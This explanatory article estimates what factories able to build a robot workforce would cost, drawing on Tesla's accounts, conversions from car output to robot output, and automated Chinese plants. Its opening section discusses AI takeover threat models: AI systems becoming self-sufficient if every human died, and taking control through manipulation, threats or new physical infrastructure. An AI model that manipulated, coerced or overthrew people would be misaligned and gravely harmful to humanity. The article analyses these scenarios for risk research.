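# The capital cost of building robot factories and automated manufacturing capacity

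## Capital cost, capacity and output

The capital cost of robot manufacturing is the money needed to build and equip the factories that make robots and their parts. Robot makers already spend this money on a modest scale. On a much larger scale, a buyer with money and working designs but no workforce might want factories that make enough robots to staff a whole industrial supply chain, doing the jobs people now do in mines, parts plants, warehouses and assembly halls. The questions are then how much those factories would cost and how soon after paying for them the buyer would have the robots.

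A country with a shrinking population might ask this for economic reasons. Writers on AI risk ask it because AI systems depend on people to make their chips and to operate and repair the power stations that supply their electricity. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes today's systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands". In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that would let them go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would soon stop running. Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND argued in Scientific American in 2025 that causing human extinction would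 be immensely hard for an AI, and he included the ability to carry on without human support among the four things it would need.

Cotra also qualifies this argument, noting that AI systems might take control while still using manipulation or threats to get people to do physical work for them. A high price for a robot workforce would therefore make one route to takeover harder but leave others open.

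Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the timing of AI self-sufficiency in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, largely because physical industry needs so much capital and time. Even with a good prototype, Lee expected it to take another 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots to work. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now keep the existing AI population running, and wanted someone to go through the production chain and count them.

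Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and gives four reasons why the loop's speed matters. First, some technologies cannot advance until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. Second, if the loop ran fast, a country ahead in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military lead over other countries. Third, AI could overthrow humanity sooner, since many ways of doing so involve new physical infrastructure that AI controls. Fourth, more industry would supply more energy and computing power, which would speed up AI development. How much each reason matters depends on what the factories cost and how long they take to build.

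### Spending, capacity and output

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, machines and tooling (the moulds, dies and fixtures that shape one particular product). Running cost is money spent on wages, materials and energy, and it recurs with every unit. For example, the press that stamps a car door is capital expenditure, and the sheet steel is running cost.

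Whether spending counts as a capital cost or a running cost depends on whose accounts one reads. A robot maker that buys a gearbox records the price as a running cost, but part of that price pays for the gearbox maker's machines and part pays its staff. This hardly matters to an ordinary company, but it matters a great deal to a buyer who wants to do without human workers, because the workers at its suppliers, and at their suppliers, also need replacing. Replacing workers with robots also shifts spending from running costs to capital costs. An employer pays wages every month, whereas a robot's owner pays most of its cost before it does any work, then pays for electricity and repairs.

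Installed capacity is the most a plant's equipment can produce in a year. The production rate is what the plant currently makes, per week or per year. In its investor update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla listed installed capacities of more than 950,000 cars a year for Shanghai and more than 250,000 Model Y cars a year for Texas, with the note "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate". A plant may run below capacity because demand is low, parts are short, or a new line is still in its ramp, the period in which output climbs from the first units to installed capacity.

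An announced target is weaker evidence than either number, since a company can announce one before it has bought the machines to meet it. In the same Tesla table, the two factories for Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, were listed as "Construction" with no capacity figure. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, has a target of 10,000 robots a year for its RoboFab plant. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, put the plant's actual output at roughly 150 to 500 a year, at most 5 per cent of the target. For their own calculations they made the judgement that RoboFab could reach 60 per cent of the target, far above its output so far.

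Capital per yearly unit is the capital expenditure on a plant divided by its installed capacity in units a year. Take an invented car plant that costs 5 billion dollars and can make 250,000 cars a year. Its capital per yearly unit is 20,000 dollars. The capital cost that each car has to carry is much smaller, because the plant goes on working. In ten years at full use it makes 2.5 million cars, and 5 billion dollars spread over them comes to 2,000 dollars a car. In general:

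capital cost per car = capital per yearly unit ÷ (years of use × share of capacity in use)

At half use, the plant makes 1.25 million cars in the ten years, and the capital cost per car doubles to 4,000 dollars. The capital cost per car of yearly capacity stays at 20,000 dollars, because capacity has not changed, but the cost per car of actual yearly output rises to 40,000 dollars. If the owner borrows the whole sum at 8 per cent and repays it over the ten years, interest raises the total to about 745 million dollars a year, or nearly 3,000 dollars a car at full use and nearly 6,000 at half use.

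The ten-year period is also an assumption, and it does not suit a buyer who needs to recover the factory's cost sooner. Forethought observes that the current cost of making a robot includes only part of the factory's cost, since manufacturers spread that cost over many years. If a new factory had to pay for itself in one year instead of ten, each robot would have to cover ten times as much capital. In the car example, that means 20,000 dollars per car instead of 2,000. Capital per yearly unit is therefore a better guide to the cost of a rapid build-up, while the spread-out figure better reflects what the product costs once the industry has settled down.

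Capital cost per unit of capacity is misleading if the cost is divided by a production target or current output instead of capacity. Suppose a plant costs 5 billion dollars and can make 250,000 cars a year, which is 20,000 dollars per car of yearly capacity. If the owner has announced a target of 500,000 cars a year but is currently making 25,000, dividing by the target gives 10,000 dollars and dividing by current output gives 200,000.

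### The kinds of robot and how many factories make

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) includes self-driving cars, drones, humanoids and factory-line manipulators among robots. Denain and Rivière cover only five kinds of robot.

A robotic arm is a chain of rigid links on a fixed base. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, a typical industrial arm has four to seven steel or aluminium links. A wheeled robot is a powered base that carries a load or a tool. Quadrupeds walk on four legs, and drones fly. A humanoid has two arms and a roughly human shape, and works in spaces designed for people. It is mechanically the most demanding of the five, with 20 to 30 or more high-performance actuators in CSET's comparison. An actuator consists of the motor, gearing and sensors that move one joint.

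| Kind | Output in 2025, as Denain and Rivière estimate it | Main uses or buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | mostly household vacuuming |
| Drones | about 16 million | various, with a recent surge in military use |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | electronics and car manufacturing |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | inspection, security, surveillance |
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | research and marketing |

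Most of the 33 million wheeled robots in the table are vacuum cleaners, so the table's largest number is the least relevant to replacing industrial workers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) is a better guide to machines that move goods. It reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025. The federation, the industry's trade body, drew that number from a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale it up, so the true total is probably higher, though it would have to be more than eight times the reported figure to reach one million.

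The evidence on robot arms is firmer and newer. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). These machines are the closest thing to a robot workforce that exists, though few of them make their own decisions. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) excluded the large majority of deployed industrial robots from its assessment of autonomous machines because they follow scripts or are controlled by a human operator.

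The federation's figure for humanoid robots in 2025 is about 7,000, while Epoch AI's is 16,000. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The federation counted only machines taller than 140 centimetres and, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), left out consumer and military models. But its definition allowed robots without legs, which would raise its count. By either figure, humanoid output in 2025 was under 3 per cent of the number of industrial robots that factories installed. Bank of America's analysts expect shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026.

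Few of the humanoid robots sold in 2025 were replacing workers. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data for AI models. She said carmakers were still running small trials, usually with fewer than ten robots and always with fewer than 100. *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026) similarly reports that most real-world projects were still small trials at the end of the year, and that subsidies, strategic investments and partnerships between suppliers drove most of them.

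### Why estimates count in humanoids

One reason to measure a robot workforce in humanoids, even though they are the rarest and least proven robots, is that they could use existing equipment. Forethought notes that most of this equipment was designed for human workers, and for that reason expects many of the first general-purpose robots to be humanoid. A robot with human reach and hands could take over a workstation without anyone rebuilding it.

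The other justification for assuming humanoids is that it simplifies the arithmetic. Governments and companies know how many people work in an industry. Dividing that number by the replacement ratio, meaning the number of full-time human workers whose output one robot supplies, gives the number of robots needed. If one humanoid did the work of two people, an industry with a million workers would need 500,000 humanoids. An estimator could then use the price of each robot and the capital per yearly unit of the factories that make them. For a mixed fleet, the estimator would first have to decide which machine does each of thousands of tasks, and how much of it.

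Lee argues that for most tasks there is already a simpler robot that can do 90 per cent of the job if a person puts the box of parts next to it, and that this robot is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. Forethought expects large efficiency gains once designers stop requiring machines to suit human bodies. It describes self-replication as the work of many different machines across a set of factories, since no single robot is likely to be able to build a copy of itself.

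In Lee's example, humanoids would still matter to the buyer with no workforce. An ordinary plant can cheaply hire someone for the last tenth of the job, but this buyer has to use a general-purpose robot for it or redesign the work to eliminate it. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to take over these scattered tasks, much as general AI models took over many kinds of writing and coding at about the same time. Lee thinks these tasks will keep people necessary for a long time, but would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that this view is wrong.

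A capital cost estimate based on the number of humanoid robots needed can be too high or too low. It is too high where a fixed robot arm or a wheeled cart could do the same work for less. Because a humanoid replaces only the worker, the estimate is too low if it leaves out the machines the worker used. A buyer who takes over existing factories gets their lathes, presses and furnaces, but one who builds new factories has to buy that equipment as well as the robots.

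Counting in humanoids makes factory costs easier to estimate. Humanoid plants have very little history of running at volume, but they can be compared with car plants, which have a long one. Denain and Rivière judge car assembly to be mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other kinds of factory work.

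## What car plants and Tesla's gigafactories cost

Tesla is a convenient carmaker to start with because it publishes the installed capacity of each plant. Based on its accounts, Tesla has spent roughly $18,000 on average for the capacity to make one car a year, and probably much less in Shanghai. The cost per robot depends on how many robots a plant could make in place of each car, and two published estimates of that number differ by a factor of ten.

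### Tesla's capacity and its accounts

The newest capacity figures, for the third quarter of 2026, come from Su Yang's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (2026), a Tencent News article on Tesla's results. Tesla can build more than 550,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars a year at Fremont in California, more than 950,000 at Shanghai, and more than 375,000 Model Ys each at Berlin and Texas. Texas can also build more than 125,000 Cybertruck pickups and more than 125,000 Cybercab driverless taxis. The total is at least 2.5 million vehicles a year. Tesla has also started producing the Semi, an electric lorry, in Nevada, but its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gave no capacity for that line.

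Costs are harder to determine because Tesla reports the value of its property by region, not by plant. Tesla's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), divides its long-lived assets between the United States, Germany and everywhere else. These are book values, meaning what Tesla paid minus depreciation for age and wear. Their advantage over announced budgets and forecasts is that they cover money Tesla has already spent. For example, analysts expected Tesla to spend about 7.5 billion dollars on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, but according to Su it spent 4.7 billion.

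The table below compares the values at the end of 2025 with the capacities Tesla listed in late 2025 and early 2026. Those capacities totaled 2.35 million cars a year, including 100,000 from the Fremont lines for the Model S and Model X, Tesla's older luxury models. The total did not yet include the Cybercab or the latest expansion of Model Y production in Texas.

| Region and car plants | Cars a year | Value of assets | Value per yearly car |
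|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Berlin) | 375,000 | $4.8 billion after depreciation | $12,700 |
| Other countries (Shanghai) | 950,000 | $4.6 billion after depreciation | $4,900 |
| United States (Fremont, Texas) | 1,025,000 | $35.8 billion after depreciation | $35,000 |
| Whole company, buildings and equipment in use | 2,350,000 | $42.0 billion at purchase cost | $17,900 |

The German row comes closest to the cost of a single plant. It includes everything else Tesla owns in Germany, such as service centres and chargers, so the Berlin factory's own book value is somewhat lower. The row also shows value after depreciation, so Tesla originally paid more. Across the company, Tesla has written off about a third of the purchase cost of its property, plant and equipment. If it had written off the same share in Germany, the original cost would be about 7.1 billion dollars, or 19,000 dollars per yearly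 car. Berlin is one of Tesla's newer plants and has had less time to depreciate, so the original cost probably lies between 12,700 and 19,000 dollars per yearly car.

For Shanghai, the book value is at most 4,900 dollars, because the 4.6 billion dollars covers every country except the United States and Germany and includes a second Shanghai factory that makes Megapacks, large batteries for electricity grids. Adjusting for depreciation at the company's average rate raises the limit to about 7,300 dollars at purchase cost. The plant may have depreciated more than average, which would make the limit higher.

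The American figure is nearly useless as a car plant cost because it includes AI training computers, battery factories, offices, unfinished buildings, and solar and storage systems that Tesla leases to customers. If all of the company's AI infrastructure, energy systems and construction in progress were in the United States, subtracting them would leave 15.6 billion dollars, or about 15,300 dollars per yearly car. That subtraction removes too much for the computers, which the accounts value at purchase cost while valuing the other assets after depreciation, and it leaves in the battery plants and chargers. The accounts don't separate Texas from Fremont or Nevada.

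The bottom row avoids the problem of depreciation by using purchase costs. It includes land, buildings, improvements to rented premises, machinery and tooling, but not computers or anything still under construction. It also includes energy storage factories and service centres, so it overstates the cost of a car plant. But Tesla bought these assets over many years, and because of inflation, replacing them today would probably cost more than the accounts show.

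### Why the cost per yearly car varies

Germany's value per yearly car is more than two and a half times the ceiling for Shanghai. The plants' ages could explain some of the difference, but probably not all. For Shanghai to have cost even 12,700 dollars per yearly car, Tesla would have had to spend 12.1 billion dollars there and write off more than 60 per cent of it, almost twice the company's average share. Cheaper construction in China is a likely cause. Denain and Rivière find that factories there also take less than half as long to build as in most Western countries. A shorter project needs fewer months of labour and hired machinery.

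Two other differences have little to do with Chinese building costs. Shanghai can build two and a half times as many cars as Berlin, so the cost of the roads, power supply and offices that any plant needs is spread over more cars. The Shanghai plant also stands on state-owned land, which Tesla has the right to use under a contract it signed with the Shanghai authorities in 2018. The regional values add up to the property Tesla owns plus its energy systems, so they include little of the property it rents. About 6 billion dollars of operating leases are recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

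A car plant's capital cost depends at least as much on how much of the product the company makes itself as on where it builds. A plant can stamp its own body panels, cast large parts, paint the body and build the battery, or it can buy some of these from suppliers. Tesla does much of this work itself. It lists capacity in Texas for more than 40 gigawatt-hours of battery cells a year, as well as plants that refine lithium and make cathode material, one of the main ingredients of a cell. A carmaker that bought its cells would report a lower capital cost per car of annual capacity, but its supplier would have had to pay for the cell plant.

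The German figure may also include battery equipment. The value of Tesla's German assets rose by 600 million dollars in 2025, and by mid-2026 the company was building a cell line in Berlin. If part of that increase was battery equipment, it raises the capital cost per car before the cells have added anything to output. A rise in the euro would also increase the dollar value of the same machines.

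Filling a site in stages also distorts the capital cost per car, because the early figure includes the cost of space that later lines will use. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed capacity of 375,000 vehicles a year for Texas, and the listed figure rose to 500,000 in the second quarter and 625,000 by the third. If the site's cost had stayed at 10 billion dollars (an invented figure), the capital cost per car of yearly capacity would have fallen from about 27,000 to 16,000 dollars in those six months. In reality, Tesla also had to buy machines for the added capacity. The opposite mistake is to divide the cost of the first phase by the capacity planned for the finished site, which leaves out the cost of the later machines.

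Government incentives can also lower the recorded cost of a plant. Tesla's filing lists a 2015 agreement with the state of Nevada on tax abatements and incentives. Relief from sales tax on machines reduces the recorded construction cost, as does any grant that a company deducts from the price of an asset, but relief from annual taxes does not. A buyer without such incentives would have to pay the full amount.

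These figures do not account for how fully the plants are used. Tesla (2026) reported making 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of 1.86 million, or about 74 per cent of its listed capacity. The Model 3 and Model Y lines ran at about 81 per cent of capacity. Tesla made only 7,004 vehicles of all other models in the quarter, although it has capacity for 250,000 Cybertrucks and Cybercabs a year. Some of the shortfall comes from new lines that are still increasing production. In the spring and summer, Tesla said battery pack supply was the main limit on vehicle production, so some assembly capacity was idle for lack of parts.

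Tesla made about 1.65 million cars in 2025, so its 42 billion dollars of buildings and equipment come to about 25,000 dollars per car made that year. Its automotive costs for 2025 included 3.78 billion dollars of depreciation, or about 2,300 dollars per car. Some of this is depreciation on cars that Tesla leases out. Subtracting the entire cost of the leasing business, about 0.9 billion dollars, leaves roughly 1,700 dollars per car.

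### Buildings and equipment

The same accounts show what the money buys.

| Type of asset | Purchase cost | Share | Per yearly car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | $11.8 billion | 28% | $5,000 |
| Improvements to rented premises | $4.4 billion | 11% | $1,900 |
| Machinery, equipment, vehicles and office furniture | $20.9 billion | 50% | $8,900 |
| Tooling | $4.9 billion | 12% | $2,100 |

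Equipment and tooling make up about 61 per cent of the total and buildings about 39 per cent. The assets Tesla added in 2025 have a similar split, with 35 per cent in land, buildings and rented premises. Equipment's share is probably higher for a car plant alone, because the total also covers stores, service centres and offices, which hold few machines for their size. But the machinery line also includes some vehicles and furniture that aren't used to make cars.

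This division helps show how much of a car plant could be reused to make robots. The building, power supply and loading bays can stay, but the tooling has to be replaced, because a die that shapes a car door cannot shape a robot's thigh. Machinery is half of the total, and whether it can be reused depends on the product. Robotic arms, conveyors and machining centres may be adaptable, but a press built for car bodies or an oven built to bake their paint is of little use for making something the size of a person.

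### How many robots could replace one car

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses mass to estimate how many humanoid robots the world's car factories could make. The factories produce 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If the factories switched to robots and produced half as much mass, they would make 844 million robots a year, or 9.4 for each car they make now. Todd rounds the total to a billion.

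Denain and Rivière convert car production to robot production by floor area. They divide the 6,000 humanoids a year that they think Agility's RoboFab could make by the plant's 70,000 square feet, which gives about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, so the space that now produces ten cars would produce about nine robots. Applied to Todd's 90 million cars, this ratio gives about 80 million robots a year instead of 844 million.

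Both methods depend on a weak number. Todd gives no derivation for the 50 per cent efficiency, asks readers who know manufacturing for better information, and presents the whole calculation as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Mass is a reasonable measure of how much steel a plant can press or aluminium it can cast, but a poor measure of assembly, where the work depends on the number of parts and how hard they are to fit. An 80-kilogram humanoid contains 20 to 40 precision gearboxes by Denain and Rivière's count, and each joint needs wiring, calibration and testing. Much of a car's mass also comes from suppliers of glass, tyres and seats, whose machines could not switch to making robot joints.

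The floor-area figure depends on one young factory, RoboFab, raising its output many times over. RoboFab now makes 0.002 to 0.007 robots per square foot a year. At that density, a car plant would make one robot in the space it needs for 14 to 47 cars. If RoboFab reached its full target, it would make 0.14 robots per square foot a year, or 1.4 for every car made in the same space. Denain and Rivière find a density similar to their figure of 0.09 at a factory that makes four-legged robots, which gives the figure some support, although those robots are simpler to build.

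The disagreement is really about how much space a robot takes up on the factory floor and for how long:

units per year = floor area ÷ (floor area per unit × years each unit spends on the floor)

Suppose a humanoid needs a third of the floor space of a car, including the room for people and machines to work around it. If it also spent as long on the floor as a car does, a plant could build three robots in place of each car. The ratio would fall to 0.9 robots per car if each robot spent about 3.3 times as long on the floor as a car, and rise to 9.4 if it spent about a third as long. The one-third figure for space is an illustration, but a robot maker with a working line could measure the space and time each robot needs, which would help settle the dispute about mass and floor area.

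RoboFab's staffing plan is some evidence that robots are slow to build at present. Agility plans to employ 500 people there, which means 20 robots per worker per year if the factory meets its full target and 12 if it reaches 60 per cent. Denain and Rivière's figures for a car plant the size of Tesla's in Texas imply 4,000 to 6,000 operating staff and about 550,000 vehicles a year, or roughly 90 to 140 cars per worker. On these numbers, a humanoid takes at least four times as much labour to build as a car, and possibly more than ten times. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot. That seems right, because a plant that makes a few hundred robots a year has little reason to buy labour-saving machines suited to making a hundred thousand.

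Tesla plans to replace Fremont's Model S and X lines, which have capacity for 100,000 cars a year, with a line designed to make 1 million robots a year. This implies ten robots per car, almost the same as Todd's ratio, though the robot figure is only a design target.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That implies 5.5 million square feet per plant. At their density of 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot, a plant that size could make 550,000 vehicles a year, which falls between the capacities Tesla listed for Texas in the second and third quarters of 2026. The comparison is therefore consistent with their density figure, but it isn't an independent measurement, and part of the site makes battery cells instead of cars. If the Texas plant had twice the floor area, ten would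 be enough, but the total area needed would be the same. It would take about 37 plants the size of another of their examples, Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville.

### The capital cost of one yearly robot

The assembly capital for one robot a year is the capital per yearly car divided by the number of robots that replace one car. The columns below use the ceiling for Shanghai's book value, the German book value and Tesla's average purchase cost.

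| Robots per car | At $4,900 per yearly car | At $12,700 | At $17,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 (Todd, by mass) | $520 | $1,400 | $1,900 |
| 3 (a third of the space, same time) | $1,600 | $4,200 | $6,000 |
| 0.9 (Denain and Rivière, by floor area) | $5,400 | $14,100 | $19,900 |

The full range is about 500 to 20,000 dollars. The conversion accounts for a factor of ten, and the choice of plant for a factor of less than four. A reliable figure for how long a humanoid spends on the line would therefore narrow the range more than better data on construction costs would.

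Factories able to make 10 million robots a year would cost an estimated 14 to 19 billion dollars by mass or 140 to 200 billion by floor area, as shown in the two right-hand columns. Tesla's total capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, which covered cars, robots, chips, batteries and AI computers, was 13 billion dollars. A single large company could therefore afford the lower estimate, but the higher one would take a group of such companies, a government or spending over several years.

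The floor-area figure seems too high for a mature factory because it combines the output of a plant that relies heavily on manual work with the capital cost of plants full of presses, paint shops and automated body lines. RoboFab probably has far less equipment per square foot than a car plant. As robot makers add machines, capital per square foot should rise, but output should too, and may well rise more. The mass figure looks too low because it treats a kilogram of gearbox and wiring as only twice as demanding as a kilogram of car. To match the floor-area result, a kilogram of robot would have to require about 21 times as much factory as a kilogram of car. A few thousand dollars per robot of annual capacity seems a fair central guess, though all the costs behind it come from one carmaker.

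Taking over an existing car plant would cost less because the building is already there. At Tesla's average costs, replacing only the tooling would cost about 2,100 dollars per car of yearly capacity, and replacing the tooling and every machine would cost about 11,000. That is 220 to 1,200 dollars per robot of yearly capacity when converted by mass, or 2,300 to 12,200 by floor area. At the same costs, refitting plants for all 90 million cars in Todd's calculation would take between 190 billion and 1 trillion dollars, though Chinese plants might cost less to refit. Refitting them all would also leave the world without new cars. If half the plants kept making cars, robot output would be half as large.

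These sums cover robot assembly. Tesla's accounts include the machines for making its batteries, but almost nothing for making the gearboxes, joint motors and force sensors that a humanoid needs in large numbers and a car does not. The sums are also for lines staffed by people. At RoboFab's planned ratio of staff to floor area, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers, while Denain and Rivière allow for 80,000 to 120,000, based on car plants.

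## What highly automated factories cost and what they save

Some Chinese factories run with far fewer people than an ordinary plant, and they are not especially expensive to build. The phone maker Xiaomi spent about 34 dollars per phone of yearly capacity on its plant in Beijing. That plant still has hundreds of people on its lines, though press reports sometimes describe such factories as having none. The most automated car plants have well over a thousand, many of them doing jobs that robot arms do badly.

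### Degrees of automation

A robot cell is one or more robot arms, usually behind a fence, that repeat a single job such as welding a seam. People bring the parts, clear jams and fit new grippers when the product changes. In a lights-out shift, one department runs unattended for a night or a weekend. The day shift loads enough material before leaving and repairs whatever stopped when it returns. Machining and welding suit this arrangement because the parts are stiff and arrive in the same position every time.

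A whole lights-out factory would also have to supply its own materials, switch between products, trace its own faults and do final assembly with nobody on the floor. Final assembly is usually the hardest of these tasks to automate, because cables, hoses and seals bend when a gripper picks them up. Technicians would still visit to maintain the machines.

It is often unclear which of these a company means. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) describes the Beijing plant as "100% automated in key stages". But China has four official grades of smart factory, and even the lowest requires automated key processes, according to the criteria in *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* (Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology). The phrase could therefore describe a fairly ordinary modern plant.

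Most factories have few robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. South Korea leads with 1,066, or about one for every nine employees, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the federation's figures for Japan (452), the United States (323) and China (193).

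China's figure places it only 19th, although its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total. Older rankings had it third, but the new figure uses employment data from China's national economic census, which probably count many more workers. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electrical and electronics plants took 96,400 of the robots installed in 2025, car plants 78,900, and metal and machinery plants 78,700. The International Federation of Robotics expects worldwide installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

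### Phones and air conditioners

When Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, began production, Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* reported that it cost 2.4 billion yuan and could make 10 million phones a year. Huy Duc gives the same figures. At Huy Duc's exchange rate, the cost is 343 million dollars.

New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* described production lines with no human workers, but Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, reported that about 220 people work on one 310-metre line. They inspect phones, check quality and step in when something goes wrong. People also load components into the machines that fill circuit boards, move finished phones to the packaging equipment, and clean camera lenses under a microscope. Xiaomi puts the plant's automation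 at 81 per cent.

The saving in labour is still large. Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi* reports that the line makes 600 phones an hour with 220 people, while a conventional one needed 450 people to make 300. If both staff numbers are for people working at the same time, labour per phone fell from 90 minutes to 22. At an assumed Chinese labour cost of 6 dollars an hour, that saves nearly 7 dollars a phone, or 68 million dollars a year at full capacity, which would cover the cost of the entire factory in about five years. The saving would cover the extra cost of automation sooner, since a conventional factory also costs money, but Xiaomi has not published a comparison of the two costs.

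On the same reading of the staff numbers, making 10 million phones a year at this reputedly workerless factory would take about 3.7 million hours of work on the lines, or roughly 1,800 full-time jobs.

The capacity figure is harder to interpret, because the plant has 11 lines and two could produce everything it is rated for. A line that makes 600 phones an hour around the clock would make 5.3 million a year. Perhaps most of the lines do only part of the work, or run slowly or for short hours. If all 11 could match the line that visitors saw, the capital cost per phone of annual capacity would be about $6 instead of $34.

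Two air-conditioner factories cost about as much as the phone plant:

| Plant | Investment | Yearly capacity | Capital per yearly unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi phones, Beijing | $343 million | 10 million | $34 |
| Xiaomi air conditioners, Wuhan | over $353 million | 7 million | at least $50 |
| TCL air conditioners, Guangzhou | about $290 million | 8 million | $36 |

The Wuhan figures, from the Belt and Road Portal's *Xiaomi's first smart home appliance factory starts operation*, are a planned investment and a projected peak. The Guangzhou figures come from an announcement by the manufacturer, TCL (2026). All About Industries reports that plastic moulding and sheet-metal work in Wuhan normally run without human intervention, and that machines move 94 per cent of materials. The claim about running without human intervention covers only those two stages, which handle stiff, repeatable parts,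 and not final assembly.

These costs are further evidence against estimating a robot factory's cost from the weight of its product. A phone weighs about 0.2 kilograms and a household air conditioner roughly 40, yet their factories cost similar amounts per unit of yearly output. Per kilogram of yearly output, the phone plant cost more than a hundred times as much. An 80-kilogram humanoid would need about 14,000 dollars of capital per unit of yearly output at the phone plant's rate per kilogram, and 100 dollars or less at the air-conditioner plants' rates. A humanoid has many small, precise parts as well as a lot of metal, so neither rate fits it well.

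### Car plants with dark welding shops

The Chinese electric carmaker Zeekr runs a partly lights-out factory in Ningbo, one of the best-documented examples of its kind. The plant opened in 2021 with 500 robots and had 820 by April 2025, according to The Star's *China has an army of robots on its side in the tariff war* (2025). Teams of up to 16 robot arms weld the car bodies together in an area that can run in the dark.

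Elsewhere in the plant, people install wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a car. They also feel the car bodies for flaws before painting, sand them by hand, and drive some of the forklifts. MotorBiscuit likewise reports that workers assemble the cables and technicians look after the robots.

SpaceDaily put the workforce at about 2,500, while *We've been inside the Chinese EV factory where robots outnumber people* put it at 1,700. With output of about 300,000 cars a year, that is 120 to 176 cars per worker. The second article compares this with Nissan's plant in Sunderland, England, which has over 6,000 workers and roughly the same output, or about 50 cars per worker. Part of the gap may come from differences in how many of its own parts each plant makes. A plant like Zeekr's also makes only slightly more cars per worker than the 90 to 140 that Denain and Rivière's figures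 imply for a large modern car plant, so a dark welding shop removes less of the total labour than the name suggests.

### Fanuc's robot factory

The Japanese company Fanuc, one of the largest makers of industrial robots, opened a plant near Mount Fuji around the start of 1981 to make robots and machine tools. Press accounts at the time reported that it cost about $38 million, employed about 100 people and made about 100 robots a month. At night the machining department ran with only one person, who watched from a control room. During the day, people assembled the robots from the machined parts.

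Dividing the total cost by 1,200 robots a year gives about $32,000 for each robot made per year, not adjusted for inflation. This overstates the capital cost of making robots, because some of the equipment was for making machine tools.

Fanuc later went much further. Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield reported in Business 2.0 magazine in 2003 that its robots were building about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Production stopped when the storage space was full, and lorries then took the robots away. "No workers" meant that people visited the plant only at long intervals, and the term did not cover its suppliers. The plant made a settled range of products that Fanuc had designed itself.

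### The economics of one automated station

An industrial robot arm costs less than the work of making it useful. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued the world's robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that figure refers to 2024, when factories installed 542,000 robots according to the federation's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), the average price was about $31,000.

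The buyer also needs grippers, fixtures, sensors, safety fencing, programming and testing, which the industry calls integration. The federation valued the robots sold in 2017 at $16.2 billion and the complete systems at about $48 billion, three times as much. At that ratio, a station with a $31,000 arm costs about $93,000, so halving the price of the arm would cut the total by only a sixth.

Payback time is the period in which savings cover the purchase:

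payback time = installed cost ÷ (shifts per day × (yearly cost of one worker − yearly running cost per shift))

Suppose the arm replaces one worker on each shift, and electricity and maintenance cost 5,000 dollars a year for each shift it runs. The labour costs below are round numbers, the higher for a rich country and the lower for China.

| Yearly cost of one worker | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
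|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| $15,000 | 9.3 years | 4.7 years | 3.1 years |

At Chinese wages, a station has to run all night as well as by day to be a reasonable investment. The calculation also assumes that the product stays the same. When it changes, the owner can keep the arm but has to pay for new tooling and programming, so a factory that redesigns its product every two years might never recover the cost of the slower stations.

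Robot arms are a small part of a factory's cost. Zeekr's 820 robots would cost about 25 million dollars at the average price, or 76 million with integration. A plant that makes 300,000 cars a year would cost up to 1.5 billion dollars, based on the upper limit for Tesla's book value in Shanghai. On these figures, the installed robots are about 5 per cent of the total, and most of the rest goes on buildings, presses, casting machines and paint shops.

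### Running day and night

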